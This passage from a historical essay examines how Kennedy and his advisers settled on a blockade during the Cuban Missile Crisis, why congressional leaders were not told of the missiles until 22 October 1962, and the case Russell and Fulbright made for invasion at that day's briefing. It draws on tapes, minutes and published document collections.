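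Thompson recommended a blockade when Bundy asked for his preference. The president asked what would happen to the weapons already in Cuba. Thompson replied that the United States should demand their dismantling, keep watch, and attack if the Soviets armed them. Robert Kennedy asked someone to run through the plan because "he hasn't heard the explanation of the blockade", apparently meaning the president. But Robert Kennedy called a blockade "a very slow death", and the president said it would not be enough. Later in the meeting, the president outlined a different plan, in which he would reveal the missiles on Friday afternoon and bomb them on Saturday.

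The tape kept running after he left. Bundy asked whether anyone favoured a blockade without a strike, and Thompson, McNamara and Robert Kennedy each said they did. Robert Kennedy then pressed McNamara several times on whether he would let the Soviets go on building missiles during the blockade. McNamara conceded that the work would continue and said the United States would negotiate in the meantime.

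That evening Kennedy also consulted Lovett, but their accounts of the talk disagree. Lovett recalled in 1964, with the help of notes, that he had urged a blockade as the first step. Kennedy said in a note he dictated the night they spoke that Lovett was not convinced that any action was desirable. Lovett wrote in his notes from the time that he doubted the administration would follow through on whatever it started, which may be what Kennedy had in mind.

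At about 9:15 p.m. Kennedy called the advisers to the White House residence, where reporters were less likely to notice them. Afterward he dictated a summary in the Oval Office. He said that opinions had "obviously switched" during the day from a first strike to a blockade, and that the consensus was to begin the blockade on Sunday night. Bundy still argued against any action, because he expected the Soviet Union to retaliate against Berlin and the allies to blame the United States.

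### The agreement comes apart and re-forms on 19 October

The consensus had broken down by the next morning. At nine, Taylor told the other chiefs that the president "shows a preference" for political action plus a blockade, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*. They agreed to recommend a surprise air strike instead and met Kennedy at 9:45.

In the recording of that meeting, which Naftali and Zelikow transcribe, Kennedy's main argument was about Berlin. He said an attack on Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin" and leave him no military answer except nuclear weapons. The allies, he said, would remember "the trigger-happy Americans who lost Berlin". The chiefs drew the opposite conclusion. Taylor said American promises to defend Berlin would be less credible if the United States did not respond in Cuba. General Curtis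 LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that a blockade would lead to war anyway and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

People could therefore use concern about Berlin to argue for almost any policy, including Bundy's earlier preference for doing nothing. Kennedy admitted that the Soviets might answer a blockade of Cuba with a blockade of Berlin. He still preferred to blockade Cuba, mainly because it was a less drastic first step that left both governments more room to stop before a nuclear war.

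Stern writes in the History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* that Kennedy met the chiefs "to reveal, not to consult about" his decision to begin with a blockade. Kennedy certainly leaned toward a blockade, but the recording does not establish that he had made up his mind. He asked when an air strike could be ready and how well it would work. Near the end of the meeting, General Earle Wheeler, the Army chief of staff, asked whether he was still considering whether to act at all, and Kennedy answered, "That's right." According to Bundy's private account, Kennedy asked him a few minutes later to keep the air strike option open until he returned. Kennedy also asked his brother to "pull the group together", and left to campaign in Ohio and Illinois.

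The group needed to reach agreement. Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, took notes on that day's long meeting, which the president did not attend. Teaching American History reproduces them as *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Bundy had changed his mind during a sleepless night and now wanted an air strike, because a blockade would not remove the missiles and would bring pressure for a negotiated settlement. Acheson, Dillon, McCone and Taylor agreed with him. McNamara still supported the blockade, and Ball said he was wavering. When Bundy mentioned that he had talked to the president that morning, Robert Kennedy replied with a grin that he had too, and added that a sneak attack was not in American traditions.

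Taylor argued that the missiles would be ready to fire within days and a strike would then no longer be feasible, so choosing a blockade meant giving up the air strike. Rusk split the advisers into two working groups, one under U. Alexis Johnson to prepare the blockade and one under Bundy to prepare the strike. When the groups met again at four o'clock, they spent about two hours looking for flaws in the blockade plan and little more than half an hour on the strike plan.

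During the afternoon the military representatives, especially McNamara, began to say that a strike could still follow if the blockade failed. Taylor doubted this. But if McNamara was right, Taylor's argument that a strike had to come now or never was much weaker, and those who wanted to destroy the missiles could accept a blockade as a first step. Dillon suggested using the blockade to convey an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy noticed the shift, and towards the end of the day said it was now pretty clear what the decision should be.

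The Joint Chiefs' notes differ from Meeker's account of Robert Kennedy's position that day. In the notes, he is on the team arguing for an attack and proposes striking before going to the Organization of American States, though he also warns of another Pearl Harbor. Meeker's account is the better evidence because he was in the room, whereas the notes were handwritten in 1976 from transcripts of Taylor's report to his colleagues.

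### The council meetings of 20 and 21 October

On the morning of 20 October Robert Kennedy read Sorensen's draft of a presidential speech and telephoned his brother in Chicago. The president pretended to have a cold and flew back. The meeting that began at 2:30 p.m. was the first of the crisis that the White House treated as a formal session of the NSC. Naftali and Zelikow call it the decision meeting and find four positions among the advisers:

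- Taylor and Bundy wanted to start with an air strike.
- Robert Kennedy, Dillon, Thompson and McCone wanted a blockade that served as an ultimatum, with a strike soon afterwards if it failed.
- Rusk wanted a blockade that would freeze the Soviet build-up, followed by a pause to decide what came next.
- McNamara and Stevenson, and apparently Sorensen, saw a blockade as an opening for negotiations.

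The table compares what the main advisers said in council that afternoon with their earlier views.

| Adviser | Earlier in the week | At the NSC on 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Rusk | Strike without prior negotiation (17 October) | Blockade; attack only after seeing how the Soviets and the allies reacted |
| McNamara | Full invasion, if the United States used force (18 October) | Blockade, then negotiation |
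| Taylor | Strike without prior negotiation (17 October) | Air strike |
| Bundy | No action (18 October) | Air strike |
| Robert Kennedy | Looked for a pretext to go into Cuba (16 October) | Blockade; strike if the building continued |
| Dillon | Blockade and a demand for removal, then a strike (17 October); immediate strike (19 October) | Blockade; strike after about 72 hours without a response |
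| McCone | Strike without prior negotiation (17 October) | Blockade with a 72-hour ultimatum |
| Ball | Blockade (17 October); wavering (19 October) | Blockade that also stopped oil |
| Thompson | Blockade with a declaration of war (17 October) | Blockade; strike after a warning |
| Gilpatric | Blockade with a declaration of war (17 October) | Blockade; strike possible later |

Opinion in ExComm moved towards a blockade, but not every member moved that way. Thompson and Gilpatric had preferred a blockade since 17 October. Dillon switched to supporting an immediate strike, then switched back. Bundy first favoured doing nothing and later favoured bombing.

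The National Security Council minutes show the advisers repeating their main arguments in front of Kennedy. McNamara warned that an air strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and that the Soviets could fire the rest. He thought the chiefs' plan, which now called for 800 sorties, would kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion. Taylor replied that the Soviets would camouflage the missiles if the United States waited. The president partly agreed and observed that a blockade alone would leave about fifty missiles ready by mid-December. Robert Kennedy proposed combining the two plans, with the blockade first. After hearing the others, the president said he was "ready to go ahead with the blockade" and wanted to be able to attack the missile sites by Monday or Tuesday.

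Kennedy also settled several disputes about how far to go. He told the planners to target only the missiles, although Taylor wanted to hit the bombers and fighters too. Ball wanted the blockade to stop oil, and Kennedy put that off for perhaps a week. When Stevenson proposed offering the Soviets both the Guantánamo base and the American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy sharply rejected giving up the base and refused to open with an offer on the Turkish missiles. Taylor went back to the Pentagon and told the chiefs, "This was not one of our better days." That evening Kennedy telephoned McCone to say that he had chosen the course McCone recommended. This was only roughly true, since McCone had asked for a 72-hour ultimatum and the minutes record no such deadline.

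Kennedy reconsidered the air strike on Sunday morning. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes his hour-long meeting with McNamara, Taylor, Robert Kennedy and General Walter Sweeney of the Air Force, who presented the plan. Taylor said the military could at best destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. Analysts had located about 30 but assumed there were about 48 on the island, so even a strike that met Taylor's figure would have destroyed about 27, or 56 per cent of the assumed total. Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all said that further strikes would have to follow and would lead inevitably to an invasion.

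These figures came too late to explain the choice of a blockade, but they gave Kennedy little reason to reverse it. He still ordered forces to be ready to strike on Monday morning or any time later that week. He also agreed that a strike should probably include the aircraft after all. His brother opposed a Monday strike and wanted to start with the blockade, then "play for the breaks".

The National Security Council spent much of its meeting that day revising the speech. Kennedy adopted the word "quarantine", which Rusk preferred because it avoided a comparison with the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Dillon and McCone wanted to announce that the Navy would stop all military equipment. Kennedy limited the first stage to offensive missile equipment because he expected to know the Soviet reaction within 48 hours and could extend the blockade later. He cut an invitation to a summit meeting from the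 speech, though Stevenson wanted to keep it. Dillon still thought the United States would have to invade within a week unless the Soviets stopped building at once, while McNamara doubted that even an air strike would be necessary in that time.

The council's formal record of action for 21 October lists an intelligence briefing, a discussion and revision of the speech, and reviews of the military and diplomatic plans. It lists no vote and no resolution in favour of a blockade.

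### Who decided

Kennedy created the ExComm two days after he told the NSC that he was ready to go ahead with the blockade. Many accounts therefore err in saying that the ExComm chose it, although the advisers who discussed it were nearly the same people. These accounts also suggest that a committee made the decision and the president then approved it. Rusk had told the advisers on 19 October that their group could not make the decision, which was for the president "in consultation with his constitutional advisers". The NSC could not make it either, because it was an advisory body.

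There is good evidence that the advisers' discussions nevertheless shaped what Kennedy did. They had worked on the blockade for most of a day before anyone explained it to him, and his first response on 18 October was that it would not be enough. Later in the same meeting he was still outlining a weekend air strike. By midnight he supported a blockade, after McNamara, Thompson and Robert Kennedy had all argued for one that day. The plan he approved on 20 October, with a blockade first and an air strike in reserve, was also close to the one the advisers had put together the day before while he was campaigning.

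From the night of 18 October the advisers were arguing with some knowledge of what the president wanted, although students of group behaviour often treat the week as a model of open debate. Taylor reported Kennedy's preference to the chiefs on the morning of 19 October. Robert Kennedy told the State Department meeting that he had just talked to the president, and that evening he declared the answer clear. Some of the agreement on 19 October may therefore have been agreement with the president's view, as passed on by his brother.

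Kennedy also led when his advisers disagreed with him or doubted his judgement. On 18 October Bundy, Ball and U. Alexis Johnson told him that a blockade should come with a declaration of war. Kennedy resisted, and after he left the room Bundy remarked that the president "did not fully grasp" the need for one. Kennedy's preference for a blockade without a declaration prevailed that night. He then turned down the unanimous advice of the Joint Chiefs, and on 20 and 21 October he rejected the concessions Stevenson proposed and the wider blockade that Dillon and McCone wanted.

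The minutes of 20 October record only Taylor and Bundy as still wanting to begin with an air strike, so it would be an exaggeration to say that Kennedy imposed the blockade on unwilling advisers. He had more influence over the form of the blockade than over the idea, which Thompson and others had argued for before he did. If McNamara had not persuaded most of the group on 19 October that a strike could come later, Kennedy would probably have returned to evenly divided advisers and the option of an air strike, which he had told Bundy to keep open.

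## How Congress was kept uninformed for six days

On 4 September, Kennedy told the leaders of Congress that the Soviet missiles in Cuba were for shooting down aircraft, and that he would pass on further facts as they came in. Six weeks later, while his advisers argued over a blockade and an air strike, the leaders still had only that account. Kennedy did not tell them about the new missiles until the afternoon of 22 October.

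### The briefings before the discovery

Kennedy called the September meeting partly to protect himself. Two Republican senators, Kenneth Keating of New York and Bourke Hickenlooper of Iowa, were accusing the administration of hiding a Soviet build-up in Cuba. A U-2 had photographed eight anti-aircraft missile sites there on 29 August, and Kennedy had told General Carter of the CIA to put the results "in the box and nail it shut", as Naftali and Zelikow relate. By 4 September he preferred to release the news himself. He also considered bringing in the congressional leadership, including the Republican "key gasbags", to put on record that he had told them what he knew.

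The White House invited twenty people that day, and about fifteen members of Congress came. Carter described the anti-aircraft sites, some torpedo boats and up to 3,500 Soviet military technicians, and said he had no sign of offensive weapons. Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Republican leader in the Senate, asked how long it would take to convert the sites for attack. Carter said they could not be converted. Richard Russell of Georgia, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked whether the new defences would stop American aircraft from detecting an intermediate-range missile base if the Soviets put one in.

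Kennedy conceded to Russell that information would be harder to get, and by 10 September Bundy and Rusk were asking the CIA to plan its flights over Cuba to avoid an incident. Naftali and Zelikow think this affected how soon Kennedy was warned.

Kennedy told Alexander Wiley, a Wisconsin Republican who had been calling for a blockade, that a blockade was an act of war, that it might not bring Castro down for many months and that the Soviets would obviously blockade Berlin in return. But he also said that ground-to-ground missiles would change the situation. The leaders left with a promise of more facts "as they come along". After such missiles were discovered in October, Kennedy reconsidered a blockade without consulting them.

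Apparently just after that meeting, Kennedy and McNamara spoke separately to Dirksen, Russell and Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee. The administration wanted authority to call up 150,000 reservists while Congress was in recess. Dirksen warned that men called up in 1961 were still complaining, and advised it to cite Cuba as the reason. McNamara offered to write into the resolution that nobody who had served recently would have to go again, and Kennedy told him to keep talking to the leaders before sending anything to Congress. This came close to consultation as the House committee defined it in 1973, because the decision was still open, the president took part and the leaders' advice affected the draft.

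The difference in October was that Kennedy did not think he needed a vote. History News Network's *Even Presidents Who Consult Congress Can Get into Trouble* describes him as rarely consulting legislators and, over Berlin, going to Congress only for defence money. Eisenhower had obtained resolutions in advance for Formosa (Taiwan) in 1955 and the Middle East in 1957, though he too made the later decisions without Congress. The article is wrong that Kennedy met congressional leaders only once during the missile crisis. He taped a second meeting with them on 24 October, which the Miller Center lists as *Meetings with Staff and Congressional Leadership on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) in the University of Virginia's collection of White House recordings.

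Two senators heard from the CIA shortly before the discovery. Carter briefed Leverett Saltonstall, a Massachusetts Republican, on 12 October and John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat, on 15 October. On 22 October he sent the agency's liaison with Congress to tell both men that Carter had not withheld anything from them. The liaison noted in the CIA's *Journal Office of Legislative Counsel* (1962) that the key information had not yet come in when Carter spoke to Stennis.

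The agency was defending itself here, but the dates support its account. The U-2 took its photographs two days after Saltonstall's briefing, and senior officials heard about them only late on the day of Stennis's. Carter stood in for McCone at the meetings of 16 October, so he knew by then that what he had told the two senators was out of date. The agency waited until 22 October to explain.

### How the White House kept the secret

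Kennedy kept the crisis secret mainly by continuing to appear in public. On 17 October he met the West German foreign minister, attended a church service for the National Day of Prayer, had lunch with the Crown Prince of Libya and flew to Connecticut to campaign for Democratic candidates, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy Solicits Dwight D. Eisenhower’s Advice*. When Gromyko visited the next afternoon, Kennedy read out part of his own 4 September warning and did not mention the photographs. His public schedule for 19 October listed a campaign trip to Ohio and Illinois but not the meeting with the Joint Chiefs before it.

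He used the pretended illness to break off that trip. At about 10:30 a.m. on 20 October, his staff began telling reporters and his hosts that he had a fever and was going home on his doctor's orders. He reached the White House a little after 1:30 p.m. and went for a swim, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *President John F. Kennedy Fakes a Fever* describes.

Other officials also misled the press. On the evening of 19 October, when reporters asked about a newspaper column on Soviet missiles in Cuba, a Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no information that any were there. That was false, though the spokesman may not have known it. Bundy did not tell Pierre Salinger, the White House press secretary, until the morning of 21 October, so Salinger could not have revealed the secret before then.

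By then several newspapers had worked out most of the story. Chang and Kornbluh (1998), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a collection of documents with a detailed chronology, trace how the White House delayed publication. James Reston, who ran the Washington bureau of the *New York Times*, called Ball and Bundy late on 20 October to ask about the unusual activity in the capital. They told him part of the story and asked him to wait. Salinger called Kennedy four times on 21 October to say that secrecy was breaking down. Kennedy called Max Frankel at the *Times* and Philip Graham at the *Washington Post*, McNamara called the publisher of the *New York Herald Tribune*, and all three agreed to hold their stories.

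Congress was also easier to keep uninformed because it had adjourned in mid-October for the midterm elections, and many members were away campaigning. Rusk and McNamara had testified before senators the day after the September briefing, but with Congress gone, they were much less likely to face a committee that could ask them about Cuba. Adjournment also made consultation harder, since Kennedy could no longer summon the leaders from the Capitol for a meeting the same afternoon, as he had in September.

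### The reasons for silence

The clearest reason for secrecy was military. An air strike remained possible all week, and Kennedy told the National Security Council on 22 October that he had given it up "only yesterday morning". If the Soviets had learned that he knew about the missiles, they could have hidden them or hurried to get them ready, so he had to keep the news out of the newspapers. Telling Russell or Dirksen would have endangered a strike only if one of them leaked the news.

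There was some reason to worry that members of Congress might leak the news. The Congressional Research Service's *Informing Congress* (2002) describes a secret Senate session in 1943 at which five senators reported on a visit to the war fronts. A garbled version soon reached the press. Russell, one of the five, predicted that the Senate would not hold another such session for a long time. Cuba was also a campaign issue in 1962. Dirksen told Kennedy that people at a Labor Day picnic in Illinois had wanted to talk only about Cuba. Any Republican leader who learned of the missiles in the last weeks of the campaign would have had a strong motive to use the news.

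But the 1943 leak followed a briefing to the whole Senate, and small groups kept secrets better. Franklin Roosevelt held weekly talks with congressional leaders during the war, and Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, stopped asking about the Manhattan Project when the Secretary of War told him it was secret. Russell already belonged to a small group in Congress that the CIA regularly informed about its operations. The leaders who discussed the reserve call-up on 4 September also kept it to themselves at least through the next day's Senate hearing, though that was a short time and a less important secret.

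Kennedy was meanwhile taking larger risks of a leak by telling other people. The council meeting on 20 October alone included 22 people. He had also sent McCone to brief a Republican former president, and the White House soon trusted journalists with the secret, even though their job was to publish. Telling three or four senior legislators would probably not have added much to the risk.

A second reason was to gain time to think without political pressure. This is clearest in the September tapes. McNamara feared that if Kennedy threatened action before he had a plan, "elements of the Congress and of the public" could use his words to pressure him. Even Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned Kennedy that day that publishing figures on the Soviet build-up might bring a call for action. This reason does apply to the leaders as well as the public, because they could press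 the president in private. But a president who doesn't want to hear from senior legislators until he has decided is avoiding consultation, which is no more necessary when described as secrecy.

Kennedy brought a list of prepared questions and answers to the council on 22 October, preserved in the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). The first question was why he had not acted earlier. The prepared answer gave three reasons: he had needed more evidence to win the fourteen votes required in the Organization of American States, acting earlier might have persuaded the European allies that he cared more about Cuba than Berlin, and it would have forced him to declare war on Cuba. These reasons for delaying action don't explain why he could not have shown the photographs to congressional leaders in confidence on 17 or 18 October, while he collected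 more evidence.

On 18 October, Kennedy resisted his advisers' calls for a declaration of war, which would have required Congress to meet and vote. McCone's list of options that week, which the State Department has published, also included a blockade without a declaration, for which the president would rely on resolutions that Congress had already passed. Once Kennedy chose to do without a declaration, the plan did not require him to tell Congress anything before the speech.

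Kennedy also wanted to reveal the missiles himself, with his response ready, before the Soviet Union could give its version. That was a good reason to give everyone short notice, but it cannot explain the order in which people heard.

### Who knew, and when

Most entries in the table come from Chang and Kornbluh's chronology. The entries for Eisenhower and Diefenbaker come from the Council on Foreign Relations, those for the other former presidents from the JFK Library's minutes, and the one for Stennis from the CIA journal.

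| Date and time | Who learned of the missiles | How |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October (day 1) | Kennedy and his advisers | Bundy brought Kennedy the news, and the advisers met before noon |
| 17 October (day 2) | Former president Dwight Eisenhower | McCone went to Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, to brief him |
| 17 October | Dean Acheson | Joined the advisers at the State Department |
| 18 October (day 3) | Robert Lovett | Kennedy consulted him after seeing Gromyko |
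| 20 October (day 5), late night | James Reston | Ball and Bundy gave him a partial briefing |
| 21 October (day 6) | Salinger; senior figures at three newspapers | Bundy told Salinger; Kennedy and McNamara telephoned the newspapers, which already had much of the story |
| 22 October (day 7), about 11 a.m. | Charles de Gaulle and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan | Acheson in Paris and the American ambassador in London |
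| 22 October, before 3 p.m. | Former presidents Harry Truman and Herbert Hoover | Kennedy telephoned them |
| 22 October, hour not recorded | John Diefenbaker, prime minister of Canada | Livingston Merchant, a former ambassador, briefed him |
| 22 October, hour not recorded | Senator Stennis | The CIA's liaison with Congress met him |
| 22 October, about 5:30 p.m. | Seventeen congressional leaders | Kennedy briefed them at the White House |
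| 22 October, 6 p.m. | Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador | Rusk gave him an advance copy of the speech |
| 22 October, 7 p.m. | The public | Kennedy spoke on television |

De Gaulle was told more than six hours before the leaders of Congress. They were told about half an hour before the Soviet ambassador, who received the speech while they were still with Kennedy. Kennedy gave the allies more notice but did not consult them either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy Tells the World That Soviet Missiles Are in Cuba* reports that de Gaulle let Acheson know he would have liked Kennedy to ask him first, and that Diefenbaker was openly angry at not being consulted.

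Unlike Congress, Eisenhower was consulted while every option was still open. McCone asked for his advice on 17 October, and Eisenhower leaned towards a strike on the missile sites. Kennedy could then say that he had consulted the most respected Republican in the country. But Eisenhower was retired and could not speak for the Republicans in Congress, call a hearing or vote on money for a war.

No member of Congress appears in these records as having been briefed on the missiles before 22 October. A few possible exceptions need checking:

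- **Keating** had been talking about missile sites in public, but McCone thought that he had got his information from refugees and accepted it without further proof. He may have guessed right without any official telling him.
- **Vice President Johnson** was president of the Senate under the Constitution and knew about the missiles. He was not a senator, however, and he knew as one of Kennedy's advisers.
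- **Stennis** learned on 22 October, and the CIA official showed him figures from a top-secret assessment dated the day before. Since nobody noted the hour, he may have been the first member of Congress to get an official account, by a few hours at most.
- **The leaders on the evacuation list** heard from McDermott's staff. If they did so before Monday, they knew that something was badly wrong, though not necessarily what.

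### Monday, 22 October

Bundy opened the morning staff meeting at the White House by saying that Kennedy would probably speak at seven that evening. A military aide's note of the meeting, the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 22* (1962), records that he also said the political campaign would be over for the White House from that moment, with no more trips or speeches. The president could keep up his public schedule until the speech, but after that he would no longer need it as cover.

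At 10:40 Kennedy telephoned Eisenhower, who now told him that he was "really making the only move you can make". Fifteen minutes later the State Department sent American embassies the signal to brief foreign governments. Kennedy spent the rest of the morning on the United Nations and Berlin. At noon the Air Force, under orders to act quietly, began keeping one-eighth of its B-52 nuclear bombers in the air at all times and dispersing 183 smaller bombers to civilian and military airfields.

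The White House also told twenty senior lawmakers of both parties that the president wanted to speak to them that day. Those outside Washington were to take a commercial flight or one arranged by the Air Force. Kennedy had invited the same number in September, but this time some had to cross the country at a few hours' notice to hear about a decision that was already being carried out.

At three o'clock the National Security Council met for an hour, mostly to prepare the public case. Kennedy wanted everyone to "sing one song", so as to make clear that his advisers no longer disagreed. Two days earlier Taylor and Bundy had still wanted to begin with an air strike. He mentioned that Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover all supported him. Then he went through his reasons for acting:

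- He had said publicly in September that he would respond if the Soviets took certain steps in Cuba.
- If he ignored a secret deployment so unlike anything the Soviets had done before, they would conclude that he would never act anywhere.
- Gromyko had left the impression that the Soviets would move on Berlin soon anyway, so a blockade could only bring that forward.
- Latin Americans would decide that Soviet power was rising and American power falling.

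The council also worried about looking slow. Robert Kennedy argued that even with more flights, cameras could not have detected the missile sites much before 14 October. Others pointed out that the experts on the Soviet Union had all expected Khrushchev not to send such missiles, which had made it easier to discount the refugees' reports. President Kennedy expected people to ask how Soviet missiles in Cuba differed from American ones in Turkey and Italy, and told everyone to be ready with an answer. If reporters raised the possibility of an invasion, he would ask them not to pursue it. A Pentagon group was already studying voluntary press censorship like that used in the Korean War.

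In a part of the minutes marked "Absolutely No Distribution", Kennedy reviewed the case against an air strike, including the likelihood that some missiles would survive it. Bundy added that they should not talk about the limits of a strike, because they might want to order one later. It was sensible to keep those limits from Moscow, but they were also the administration's strongest practical argument against anyone in Congress who preferred an attack.

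By Smith's account, the council also agreed to consult the congressional leaders. Four lines of the detailed minutes are still classified, but the rest records no discussion of what to ask the leaders or what Kennedy might change if they objected, and Keating is the only member of Congress it mentions. McCone reported that the London *Evening Standard* had already printed a good deal about the missiles, so its readers could have known more than most of the lawmakers then traveling to Washington.

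Seventeen congressional leaders assembled at five o'clock, according to Chang and Kornbluh. The Miller Center times the recording of the meeting from 5:30 to 6:30, so the leaders may have had to wait for Kennedy. Among them were Russell, Fulbright, Dirksen, Hickenlooper and Vinson, who had all heard him promise in September to keep them informed. Several soon told him that a blockade was too weak. The order raising the alert level of American forces worldwide was set for seven, when Kennedy was to begin his speech.

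## What the congressional leaders said on 22 October

Kennedy told congressional leaders that he would start with a limited blockade, and he asked to hear any strong disagreement. Richard Russell and William Fulbright, the Democratic chairmen of the Senate Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees, told him to invade Cuba instead. Kennedy argued with them until he had to leave for his television speech, and he did not change the plan.

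History News Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis, October 22* quotes at length from Kennedy's tape of the meeting, but almost only the exchanges with Russell and Fulbright. The fullest account of what the other leaders said is the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*, which McCone wrote two days after the meeting and which mostly paraphrases them. The Deseret News reported that the Kennedy Library released the day's recordings in December 1994, with 48 seconds cut for national security reasons.

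### Who attended

By McCone's account, the meeting ran from 5:00 to 6:35, starting half an hour before the Miller Center's recording and ending 25 minutes before Kennedy went on the air.

McCone wrote that all the leaders came except Senator Carl Hayden of Arizona, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. The Miller Center's *Meeting with the Congressional Leadership on the Cuban Missile Crisis* names thirteen legislators, compared with seventeen in Chang and Kornbluh's chronology. House Speaker John McCormack is not among the thirteen, although McCone's description implies he was there.

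| Legislator | Party and state | Position | Does McCone name him as speaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Mansfield | Democrat, Montana | Senate majority leader | No |
| Hubert Humphrey | Democrat, Minnesota | Senate majority whip | No |
| George Smathers | Democrat, Florida | Secretary of the Senate Democrats | No |
| Richard Russell | Democrat, Georgia | Chairman, Senate Armed Services | Yes |
| William Fulbright | Democrat, Arkansas | Chairman, Senate Foreign Relations | Yes |
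| Everett Dirksen | Republican, Illinois | Senate minority leader | No |
| Thomas Kuchel | Republican, California | Senate minority whip | No |
| Bourke Hickenlooper | Republican, Iowa | Chairman, Senate Republican Policy Committee | Yes |
| Leverett Saltonstall | Republican, Massachusetts | Senior Republican, Senate Armed Services | Yes |
| Hale Boggs | Democrat, Louisiana | House majority whip | No |
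| Carl Vinson | Democrat, Georgia | Chairman, House Armed Services | Yes |
| Charles Halleck | Republican, Indiana | House minority leader | Yes |
| John Taber | Republican, New York | Senior Republican, House Appropriations | No |

Kennedy brought Rusk, McNamara, McCone and Thompson to the meeting. The Miller Center also lists Ray Cline and Arthur Lundahl of the CIA. Neither list includes General Taylor or any other member of the Joint Chiefs, so the leaders could not question the chiefs, who had agreed three days earlier to recommend a surprise air strike.

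### The briefing and Kennedy's plan

McCone opened by reading a summary of the intelligence. He had gone over the text with the president, Robert Kennedy and Bundy, and changed it to fit their views. Hickenlooper asked when the missiles would be ready to fire, and McCone gave the figures from that morning's report. Hickenlooper then asked whether Cuba was connected with the fighting between China and India, which had broken out that weekend. McCone had no information on this. Thompson thought it more likely that the Soviets meant to use Cuba to force a showdown over Berlin.

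Rusk said that hard-liners seemed to be gaining ground in Moscow and that the Soviet Union was taking a very serious risk. When Russell asked whether the United States would have a better moment to act later, Rusk said he saw no prospect of one. That answer helped Russell, who went on to ask why Kennedy should wait at all.

Kennedy then recounted the week's events, starting with the photographs that had reached him on 16 October. He thought it would be a great mistake to do nothing, but he repeated the objections to an attack that his advisers had heard all week: the Soviets might fire the missiles or seize Berlin, and an air strike would leave some missiles intact.

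Kennedy had therefore decided to start with a blockade of offensive weapons, leaving out oil for the time being. Unconfirmed reports suggested that Soviet-bloc ships would try to run the blockade. The armed forces were preparing for both an air strike and an invasion, and Kennedy thought if he had to use either, he would end up invading. He admitted he did not know how the Soviets would respond.

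Kennedy told the leaders about the military preparations and the fear for Berlin. He also told them about the weakness of the air strike, which Bundy had wanted kept quiet that afternoon. But he presented the blockade as settled and asked for objections to it. The leaders could still hope to influence what he did if the blockade failed.

### Russell's case for an invasion

Russell said he could not live with himself if he stayed silent. Kennedy had warned the Soviets "time and again" not to create an offensive capability in Cuba, and they had created one anyway, so he thought the United States owed them no further warning and should gather a force as fast as it could and clear the island.

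He expected delay to lead to American deaths. A blockade would put the Soviets on alert and give the fighter aircraft in Cuba time to attack shipping or drop bombs around Miami. He assumed an invasion would follow, and the troops would then face a better-prepared enemy. A blockade would also spread American forces thin, because Khrushchev could make trouble anywhere along the edge of the non-communist world.

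Russell also argued more broadly that the United States would have to risk nuclear war at some point if it wanted to remain a great power, and he doubted that circumstances would ever be more favourable. He did not believe Khrushchev would start such a war over Cuba. But he said that the longer the Americans hesitated, the more certain Khrushchev would become that they were afraid to fight.

Kennedy first answered that an invasion would need about 250,000 men, 90,000 of them in the landings, and that nobody could assemble them in a day or two. Russell told him to assemble them, and Kennedy said that he was already doing so. Both men wanted the invasion force ready, but they disagreed about whether to announce a blockade while it gathered.

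The invasion timetable weakened Russell's argument about warning. McNamara told the meeting that he needed seven days, and Soviet intelligence or the American press would probably have noticed a force of that size gathering for a week. That would have given the Soviets much of the warning that Russell wanted to deny them, whatever Kennedy said on television. A sudden air strike could still have surprised them, but Kennedy had just explained that it would leave some missiles intact.

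Kennedy also answered that the Soviets might fire the missiles at the United States, which he called "one hell of a gamble". He told the leaders that the missiles were ready to fire, though according to McCone he said only that they might be. Either way, even a modest chance of losing several American cities was reason enough to try something less drastic first. To support his position, Russell needed much more confidence that Khrushchev would hold back, but he offered only his own belief.

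Russell and Rusk disagreed mainly over whether war was coming anyway. If it was, Russell had a good case for fighting before the Soviets finished the sites, and Rusk had just admitted he saw no better moment ahead. But Rusk had not said the fight was unavoidable. If Khrushchev might still back down, a blockade gave him time to do so, and Rusk told the leaders that this pause was one of its advantages. Russell replied that the United States did not need time to pause.

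When Kennedy read out a report from a United Nations source that the Soviets intended to take Berlin, Russell said Berlin would always be a hostage. That was a fair point, since the Soviets could threaten the city in any future crisis, but it gave Kennedy no way to defend it in this one. Russell also complained that keeping bombers in the air on alert would wear out the fleet, especially the ageing B-47s. McNamara said he had arranged for spare parts and could continue the alert indefinitely.

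At one point Russell apologised and reminded Kennedy that he had asked for opinions. Kennedy said he forgave him. Russell soon resumed, arguing that the right of self-defence, which Kennedy himself had cited in a public statement, was enough to justify an invasion.

### Fulbright's case against the blockade

Fulbright also wanted an invasion, but mainly because he thought a blockade was more likely to start a war with the Soviet Union. The Navy would have to stop Soviet ships, and if a captain refused and the Navy damaged or sank his ship, the Americans would have attacked the Soviet Union directly and on their own initiative.

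Fulbright thought an invasion would be a matter between the United States and Cuba. He described the missile sites as Cuban, even though Soviet crews manned them. Cuba did not belong to the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance in Eastern Europe, and had no defence treaty with Moscow, so he thought the Soviets would have no right to treat an attack on the island as an attack on themselves. He did not think they would react to the deaths of some of their soldiers, because he believed they placed little value on human life.

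Fulbright had argued against the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and he told Kennedy that it would be better to look for a solution at the United Nations than to impose a blockade. But when Kennedy asked him directly what he favoured, he said he wanted an all-out invasion as quickly as possible. He said Kennedy's own public statement had already justified one. McCone dates that statement to 13 February, but the State Department's editors presume that Fulbright meant Kennedy's statement of 13 September.

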